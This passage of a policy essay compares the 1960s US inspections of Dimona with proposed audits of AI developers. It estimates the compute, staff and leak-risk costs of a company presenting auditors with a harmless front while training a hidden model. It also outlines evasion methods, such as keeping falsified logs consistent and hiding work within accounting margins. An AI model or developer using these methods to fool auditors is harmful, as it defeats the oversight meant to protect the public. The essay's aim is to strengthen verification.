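Power records would provide a separate check. Suppose each chip, with its share of cooling and other equipment, draws 1.4 kW. The declared site should then never need more than about 14 MW, so a steady 20 MW would suggest roughly 4,000 extra chips. The grid operator would have its own figures, so inspectors would not have to rely on the company's meter. At Dimona, regular observation of the cooling towers could have served the same purpose.

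But electricity use can't show what the chips were computing, so inspectors would also have to check the declared workloads. They might take a copy of a model saved partway through training, repeat the next short stretch of the declared run, and see whether they got the same result. This would test the company's logbook against training results, which are hard to invent afterwards.

Brundage and colleagues would add unannounced inspections, rewards for employees who report unaccounted-for computing power, and several audit teams chosen independently of one another. They would also have inspectors take some chips apart to look for tampering. They admit that compute accounting is technically difficult, and that auditors at the lower levels will probably have to trust companies' figures.

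### The Dimona terms and the new ones

| | Dimona, 1961–69 | Tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 | Hugging Face investigation, 2026 | Proposed level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Usually months of negotiation | Arranged with OpenAI | Arranged with OpenAI; began the day they reached agreement | Short or none |
| Duration | From 40 minutes to over 11 hours | Not published | Six days in three visits | Continuous |
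| Choice of rooms | Almost any building, if time allowed | The versions OpenAI supplied | Seven agreed questions; further data on request | Any system or facility |
| Instruments | No cameras; by 1967, no measuring instruments | The evaluators' own tests | AI agents to search the data; no access to the main model | Hardware checks and automatic monitoring |
| Samples | None | The model's answers and raw reasoning | About 1,300 transcripts | Weights, training data and chips |
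| Records | Shown on site; no documents handed over | Answers to a questionnaire | Copies of data, but no direct search | Tamper-evident logs |

AI evaluators can take far more samples than the American visitors to Dimona could, because they can repeat a test as often as their time and budget allow. But a smear taken at Dimona would have come from the real site. Evaluators who work through an interface usually have to trust the developer that they are testing the model the public will get, and that no more dangerous model is in use elsewhere.

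AI auditors have less freedom to choose what they inspect than the American team had at Dimona in 1966. That team picked buildings at random and went in. The investigators at OpenAI could ask for more data and often got it, but an OpenAI employee had to fetch it. The EU's AI Office can demand documents and access to a model under threat of a fine, but it has to know what to ask for.

Auditors also need a rule for when a company refuses a request, as Israel did when the 1967 team asked for smears. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors count a refusal of access against the company unless it is adequately justified, as financial auditors already do. The company could take the dispute to an independent arbitrator, so that real security concerns would still be heard.

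## What a false front would cost an AI developer

Suppose an AI company promises not to train a certain kind of dangerous model, then shows auditors a safe product while a second team trains the dangerous one. No AI company is known to have done this, so the estimates below depend on assumptions. They cover only the extra resources needed to hide the project, not the chips and researchers it would need even if it were public.

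### Building the front and preparing for auditors

Burying the plant was probably the largest cost of Israel's deception that anyone can estimate. An AI developer would have no comparable expense, because copying a model costs almost nothing. Developers also keep several versions of their models, as the confusion over Llama 4 showed, so a harmless version may exist before anyone thinks of deceiving an auditor.

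If auditors can only send prompts and read the answers, the false front can be very small. Running a harmless model on 100 chips for a month, at $2 per chip per hour, would cost $144,000, less than half of Brundage and colleagues' lowest cost estimate for the simplest kind of audit.

A false front is harder to maintain once auditors can see the company's records. Dimona's operators had to keep a logbook that visitors read for a few hours and could not take away. In a data centre, software automatically records which jobs ran on which chips, who started them and how much data moved. Other departments use some of the same records for billing and repairs. Digital records are easier to alter than paper ones, but a false entry has to match every other record of the same event, including copies that whoever alters it may not know about.

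Keeping the records consistent would take skilled staff. If it took twenty engineers who cost the company $1 million a year each (both figures are guesses), the total would be $20 million a year. At Dimona, preparing for all six annual visits probably cost less than half a million dollars in pay.

The Israelis could also predict most of the Americans' questions, because the teams asked about the same fuel, waste and uranium every year. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to run their tests in secure environments where the company can't watch. A company would then have to prepare for tests it had never seen, and the auditors could reuse the tests.

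### A hundred thousand chips

Lost output is the easiest part of the overhead to calculate. Suppose the company has 100,000 chips, each worth $2 an hour. A day's computing is then worth $4.8 million, and a year's about $1.75 billion. If auditors visit for ten days a year, and the company uses every chip for the false front during their visits, it loses $48 million, or 2.7 per cent of its annual computing bill. Dimona would have lost more of its output, perhaps 4 to 6 per cent, if its operators did swap the reactor's fuel before each visit.

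The price of chips affects the dollar figure but not the percentage, which is just ten days out of 365. Two dollars an hour was about right last winter for the H100, an older Nvidia chip. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. By late November, $2 was too low for all four chips priced in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

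| Nvidia chip | Price per hour, 28 November 2026 | One day on 100,000 chips | Ten days |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $2.95 | $7.1 million | $71 million |
| H200 | $6.88 | $16.5 million | $165 million |
| B200 | $9.52 | $22.8 million | $228 million |
| B300 | $10.85 | $26.0 million | $260 million |

The newer chips do more work in an hour, so a company might need fewer of them. It might also pay less than these prices if it owns its chips or rents them on a multi-year contract.

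Prices are also unstable. The H200 rose by 14.7 per cent in the week before these figures, while the B300 fell by 5.7 per cent. At about the same time, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply. A company with idle chips could use them for a show at little cost, much as Israel could show visitors its idle uranium plants.

The value of a lost day also depends on what the company would have sold. Phillips (2026) found in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that chip rents and the price of tokens, the units of text AI companies charge for, moved in opposite directions in 2026. A developer that sells answers would therefore value the ten days differently from one that rents out spare chips.

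Under continuous monitoring, the company has to keep up the false front all year, rather than only until the auditors leave. The cost then depends on the share of the company's chips that the false front occupies. The table again uses a price of $2 an hour.

| How long the auditors watch | What the show takes up | Cost per year | Share of the annual bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six days, the length of the Hugging Face investigation | Every chip | $29 million | 1.6 per cent |
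| Ten days | Every chip | $48 million | 2.7 per cent |
| Three months | Every chip | $432 million | 25 per cent |
| All year | A tenth of the chips | $175 million | 10 per cent |
| All year | Half the chips | $876 million | 50 per cent |

These estimates are upper limits, because the front could earn money. If the harmless model has paying customers, their payments cover the cost of the chips that run it. Similarly, much of the research at Dimona was real, and Israel would probably have funded it anyway. A company with a large legitimate business could therefore have a convincing front at almost no extra cost.

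Continuous monitoring would leave the company less room for a hidden project. If auditors could account for every chip at every hour, the harmless work would have to fill the whole site, and the company would in effect be keeping its promise. It could continue the hidden project only if it used chips the auditors didn't know about or if their accounts were inaccurate.

Even a small error in the accounts could hide a project. One that used 10,000 chips for 100 days would need 24 million chip-hours, or 2.7 per cent of the site's yearly total of 876 million. It could go undetected if the accounts had a 3 per cent margin of error. The 1966 uranium balance was far more precise, with a discrepancy of about 0.05 per cent, but the team had relied on Israeli records for nearly half of the uranium, which it had not seen.

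### Staff, suppliers and the risk of exposure

A company would probably find it much harder than Israel did to keep its people quiet. About 150 people worked in the underground plant in Mordechai Vanunu's time. If the number was similar from 1966 until he spoke out in 1986, that adds up to about 3,000 person-years of work, and only Vanunu is known to have gone public.

If 150 people at an AI company knew about a false front and were as discreet as the people at Dimona, the chance that at least one of them would speak out in a given year would be about 5 per cent. If each was ten times as likely to talk, the chance would be about 39 per cent. These estimates are very rough, because the Dimona rate comes from one man and people's decisions to speak out depend partly on their colleagues.

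The higher figure seems closer to the truth for a company. Its employees often leave for competitors, and few think their country's survival depends on their silence. Vanunu went to prison for eighteen years, whereas a government that wants to regulate AI may protect or even reward someone like him. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from 2025, relies partly on whistleblowers. It argues that people working on a secret AI project may report it because they are afraid of what they are building. It suggests paying them, but warns that governments may see this as paying citizens to betray their country. That objection is weaker when the employer is a private company.

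The company could try to tell very few people. Some people working on the hidden project might not even know it was hidden, because they had never heard what their managers told the auditors. This was probably true of many people at Dimona. The American side also kept quiet about the visits, and in its covering letter of April 1966, the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission (1966) asked Congress to keep even the fact of the visit secret. An Israeli technician who might have corrected the false account had no way of knowing about it. AI auditors could avoid this problem by showing employees what the company has declared.

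An AI developer's outside suppliers would also know something about its operations. The developer may rent its chips from a cloud company, and it needs too much electricity to buy unnoticed. Israel depended on Saint-Gobain and a few French officials, who had their own reasons to keep quiet and did so for two decades. A cloud or power company usually has less reason to lie for a customer, although some cloud companies own shares in the developers they serve.

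The expected cost of exposure depends on the penalty as well as the chance of a leak. The European Union's AI Act lets the Commission fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of turnover, which would be $1.5 billion for a developer with a turnover of $50 billion a year. With a 5 per cent chance of a leak, the expected cost would be $75 million a year, and with a 39 per cent chance, about $590 million. Both are more than the $48 million of lost computing, but they assume that every leak leads to the maximum fine. Penalties under American state laws are so small that the same calculation would give almost nothing. Israel faced no penalty when Israeli sources told the Americans about Dimona in 1967.

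### Which audit rules raise the cost

The company would lose computing power in the ways described above only if auditors could see what its chips were doing. If they see only an interface, the company doesn't have to interrupt anything, however long they stay. Access to the real system therefore comes before the other rules.

#### Surprise

Israel usually had months of notice, and Eshkol chose the weekend of the 1965 visit. Dimona's staff could spend a few weeks preparing and then go back to work. If the Americans could have arrived on any day, the Israelis would have had to keep the site ready for them all year.

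Unannounced inspections therefore make a false front about as hard to maintain as continuous monitoring does, without auditors having to be there all the time. But they work only if the auditors can recognise what they find. Suppose hidden work is under way on half the days of the year, and auditors make four surprise visits. If they always recognise the work, they have a 94 per cent chance of catching it. If they recognise it only one time in five, the chance falls to 34 per cent. The 1966 team had some element of surprise because it picked buildings at random, but it didn't recognise what was beneath it.

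A right to surprise inspections also has to be used. Governments that signed the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that none has ever taken place. The threat of one may still have deterred some cheating, though nobody can measure how much.

#### Duration

The Americans never spent more than a day at a time at Dimona. Shutting the reactor down for a one-day visit would have reduced Israel's plutonium output by at most about 25 grams, compared with up to three quarters of a kilogram for a month-long stay. An AI company that stopped its hidden work during audits would likewise lose more in three months than in ten days, as the table shows. A company facing a three-month audit might prefer a permanent front that used a tenth of its chips, because that would take less computing from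 its hidden work than stopping the work for more than about 36 days.

#### The auditors' own measurements

The 1967 team asked to take smears, and the Israelis refused. If they had agreed, they would have had to remove traces of plutonium from any surface the Americans might choose, and they couldn't have been sure they had succeeded. AI auditors could do something comparable by running their own tests on the model the company really uses and measuring its computing and electricity use with their own equipment. A company can prepare its own records in advance, but it can't be sure what the auditors' tests and measurements will show.

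#### Suppliers' records

Dimona's records left out the uranium from Argentina, which the Americans learned about from Canadian intelligence rather than from visiting the site. Sales records can similarly reveal chips that a developer leaves out of its own records. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), manufacturers have produced 20.2 million AI chips, and researchers can trace 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Much of the rest is probably traceable too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for.

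A million chips is ten times the number in the example above, so sales records can't yet rule out a hidden site of that size. According to the same paper, hiding 100,000 chips as powerful as the H100 is difficult, partly because investigators can combine several methods, including gathering information from electricity companies and whistleblowers. For a single company, the records of its main suppliers may be enough, since auditors need to trace only that company's purchases.

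#### Protected interviews

When the engineer J. Lavi gave the Americans an unwelcome uranium figure in 1964, his director was there to correct him. The U.S. inspection team recorded that escorts were always present, so no staff member could have spoken to the visitors in confidence.

Other Israelis did talk, including the American embassy's sources in February 1967, described by Burr and Cohen. But the team that visited Dimona that April could have asked the staff about a reprocessing plant only in front of their employers. If an AI auditor can choose whom to interview and talk to them alone, a company with a false front runs the risk that anyone who knows about it will tell the auditor.

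Interviews and suppliers' records probably give auditors the most for their money. They cost little compared with months of monitoring, and the company can't control them by changing its own systems. Longer or unannounced audits do more to raise the computing cost of a false front, but only once auditors have access to the chips.

### Is one Israeli case enough?

Dimona is famous partly because the deception worked, so it is weak evidence of how often deceptions succeed. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) is a better guide because it compares the records of many inspection systems. The mature ones, such as those for the treaties limiting American and Soviet missiles, have had no known major failures. The few known attempts at serious cheating were all detected. This record would not include an undetected violation, but it is still much better than the record at Dimona.

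The safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) were weaker until the 1990s, and did worse. They concentrated on the nuclear sites that governments had declared, and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. In each case, the country was found out or gave up before it had a weapon. Israel never accepted these safeguards at Dimona, but the American visits there had the same weakness. This suggests that Dimona was an extreme example of a common problem, and that governments later learned to deal with it.

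A company also lacks a government's power to keep secrets. Israel could guard Dimona with soldiers and imprison people who talked about it. Al Majalla's *How Israel deceived the US and built the bomb* recounts that when the Americans pressed Ben-Gurion in 1960, he told their ambassador that "we are not a satellite of America". A company can't claim that kind of independence from a court. These differences are a strong reason to expect a company's deception to fail sooner, unless a government wants the hidden project to succeed. Officials could then use secrecy laws to help the company, and its auditors would be in much the same position as the Americans at Dimona.

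Another difference is that Israel was dealing with a patron that didn't want a quarrel. The title of the National Security Archive's *Duplicity and Self-Deception* (2020) suggests that the Americans were partly to blame for the failed visits. A regulator with no stake in an AI company might press harder.

But many AI auditors do have a stake in what they find. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor may expect future work, or continued access, to depend on favourable findings. Other industries often become concerned when a single client provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of an auditor's fees. With so few leading AI developers, auditors may find it hard to stay below such a limit. Brundage and colleagues would therefore bar companies from paying their own auditors at the two highest levels of audit. That would remove the financial pressure, but a government that depended on a company's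 products might still prefer not to know about any problems.

The comparison is weakest on the speed of change. Dimona's reactor could make only a limited amount of plutonium a year, and the 1967 team thought Israel would need 12 to 18 months to build a reprocessing plant. AI auditors can't count on that much warning. Brundage and colleagues say audit conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks. A company could show auditors a harmless operation in March and start something dangerous in April without needing a false front.

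Under one proposal, certificates would lapse when a company makes an important change to the model, its safety settings or the way customers use it. Auditors would review slow-changing matters, such as management, once or twice a year and monitor fast-changing ones automatically.

Rapid change in AI would also make deception more expensive. A front built around last year's model would soon look out of date, so the company would have to keep improving it. Delays would hurt the company more than they would have hurt Israel, which could store used fuel and reprocess it later without losing anything. A hidden AI model that fell six months behind might no longer be worth hiding.

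### What verification researchers think of the nuclear model

Researchers who study how to verify AI agreements disagree about how much they can borrow from nuclear inspections. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) calls the IAEA's mix of site inspections and interviews the gold standard in arms control. It suggests that inspectors of large data centres could check a few randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering, which would protect most trade secrets. It acknowledges that inspections are politically difficult. Soviet objections delayed agreements during the Cold War, and the first agreements, in the early 1970s, relied on satellites and other remote methods instead.

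Scher and Thiergart argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that physical inspections can often make up for technical tools that don't exist yet. They write mainly about governments but say the same methods could be used to regulate companies. An Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), concludes that even on pessimistic assumptions, countries could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One of its schemes would require countries to build special verification hardware and install it in the data centres.

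The argument against the comparison is that nuclear inspectors can measure something physical. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, for example, inspectors could tell types of missiles apart by the neutrons they gave off. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that no instrument can show in advance whether an AI system will cause harm. Researchers are trying to work out what happens inside these systems, but their methods don't yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

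This is a serious problem for anyone trying to certify that a model is safe. It matters less for detecting a false front, where auditors mainly need to know whether they have the right model and whether the company has other large projects. Counting chips and measuring electricity use can help with the second question, and neither requires understanding how a model works internally.

Physical measurements would be much less useful against a small project. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues that AI research is harder to detect than the activities covered by earlier arms agreements, because it needs relatively few chips and leaves few other physical traces. The IAEA checks published scientific papers for signs of nuclear work, and AI inspectors could do the same, but this would catch only researchers who weren't trying to hide. The paper also recommends anonymous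 channels for whistleblowers and research into lie detection.

Biological weapons are a discouraging precedent for detecting small AI projects, since a small laboratory can also be hard to find. The treaty that bans them has no formal verification system, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes it as notoriously violated. Auditors would probably have to rely on an informant to find a hidden AI project that used only a few thousand chips.
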